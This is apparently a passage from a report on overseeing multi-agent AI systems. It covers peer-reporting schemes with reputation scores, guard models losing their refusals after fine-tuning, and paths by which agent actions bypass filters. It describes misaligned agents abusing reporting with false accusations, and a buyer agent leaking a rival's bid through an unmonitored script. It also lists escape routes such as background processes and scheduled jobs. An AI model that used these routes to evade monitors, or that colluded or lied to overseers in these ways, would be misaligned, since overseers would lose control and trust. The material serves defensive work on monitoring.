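Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of acting on reports. For each, they plotted the share of misaligned agents removed against the share of compliant agents removed, and divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 therefore means that the method does no better than chance:

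| After a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system removes the accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, and the system removes agents whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| The system weighs reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

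A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters checked the reports, using the accused agent's recent actions, the norms and the reporter's reasons. Adding it improved the result in all 12 tested combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. This works like the two-stage review, with another agent's report as the first stage, and suggests that even a very small classifier can be useful when something else has already raised suspicion.

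The score of 0.72 shows the risk of trusting such a classifier too much. Removing every agent whose report fails the check may discourage lies, but it can also remove honest agents, because they sometimes make mistakes and the small model sometimes rejects true reports. In the chatbot setting, this rule did worse than removing agents at random. But against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system, it did best in all three settings, because those agents filed so many false reports that the rule soon removed them.

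The reputation methods reduce a false reporter's influence without removing it. Each agent has a reliability score based on the number of its reports that the check has confirmed (*v*) and rejected (*f*):

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. After one rejected report, its score drops to 1/2, and a single report from it is no longer enough. An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones, which keeps its score steady. The version with growing penalties therefore replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). If *k* is 3, the first rejected report lowers a new agent's score to 0.33, the second to 0.17 and the third to 0.10. Honest agents also lose influence when they make mistakes, but they stay in the system. This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

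An operator who keeps a similar record of the agents that a norm classifier flags should count only confirmed violations. The thresholds will also need to be retested, because half of the simulated agents were misaligned and the share of removals that are justified depends on that proportion. Suppose a method removes 60% of misaligned agents and 10% of compliant ones. If half of the agents are misaligned, 86% of the removals are justified, but the share falls to 11% if one agent in 50 is misaligned.

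### Retraining can damage a guard model

A filter must be updated as rules and agents change, but fine-tuning it on new material can make it worse at its original task. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for words that indicate a refusal. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakened but did not collapse.

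The researchers suggest that guard models are fragile because they rely on a few internal patterns to separate harmful from harmless text, and training on anything else can overwrite these. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × (movement along the safety directions)²

The safety directions are the patterns of internal activity that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the original model. The penalty grows as the new training shifts the model's activity along these directions, and λ increases when the new task and the penalty would change the parameters in opposite ways. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after the same training.

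These results call for caution for several reasons. The test used only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's decline is a change from seven refusals to one. Guard models normally output labels rather than refusals, and WildGuard's score of 35% before any fine-tuning suggests that the keyword search didn't measure its ability to classify. Alpaca also trains models to answer questions, so some of the loss may come from a change in the models' output format. In Granite Guardian, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero, which would be surprising after fewer than 200 small updates and could indicate a technical fault.

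An operator would normally retrain a norm classifier on labelled messages, which should do less damage than training on general instructions. Any damage that remains is easy to test for. Uber requires every new version of its rules to pass a fixed set of clear cases, and operators should test retrained classifiers the same way. The set needs to be much larger than 20 items. With 20 violations, a recall of 85% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a real decline to 75% could be mistaken for chance. With 200 violations, the standard error is 2.5 points.

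### Actions that never reach the filter

A filter can judge only what passes through it. If the buyer agent runs a script that uploads the bids to a server the supplier agent can read, a classifier that checks messages has nothing to flag. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection or a job scheduled for later. They then worked out which paths a check would cover in each of several positions:

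| Position of the check | Paths always covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its remote tools | 1 |
| The same gateway, with local tools also routed through it | 3 |
| Inside the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls | 5 |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Some configurations cover a few more paths, and an operator can close others, for example by blocking direct network connections. But five paths bypass every check outside the kernel, so adding a second such check doesn't help with them. They include files that a tool writes directly, programs that keep running in the background after a tool call ends, and scheduled jobs.

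Toyoda and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of 15 actions, using a separate sensor in the kernel to record what happened. The actions covered only four of the paths, so most of the analysis remains untested. A gateway and a permission check inside the agent's program checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. On these figures, the two set-ups together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

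Kernel-level coverage, however, is of limited use to a norm classifier. The records contain file names and network addresses but no message text, and they don't identify an action's tool or conversation. They could show that the buyer agent's script had connected to the supplier's server, but the classifier couldn't tell from them whether the script had sent an order or the rival's bid.
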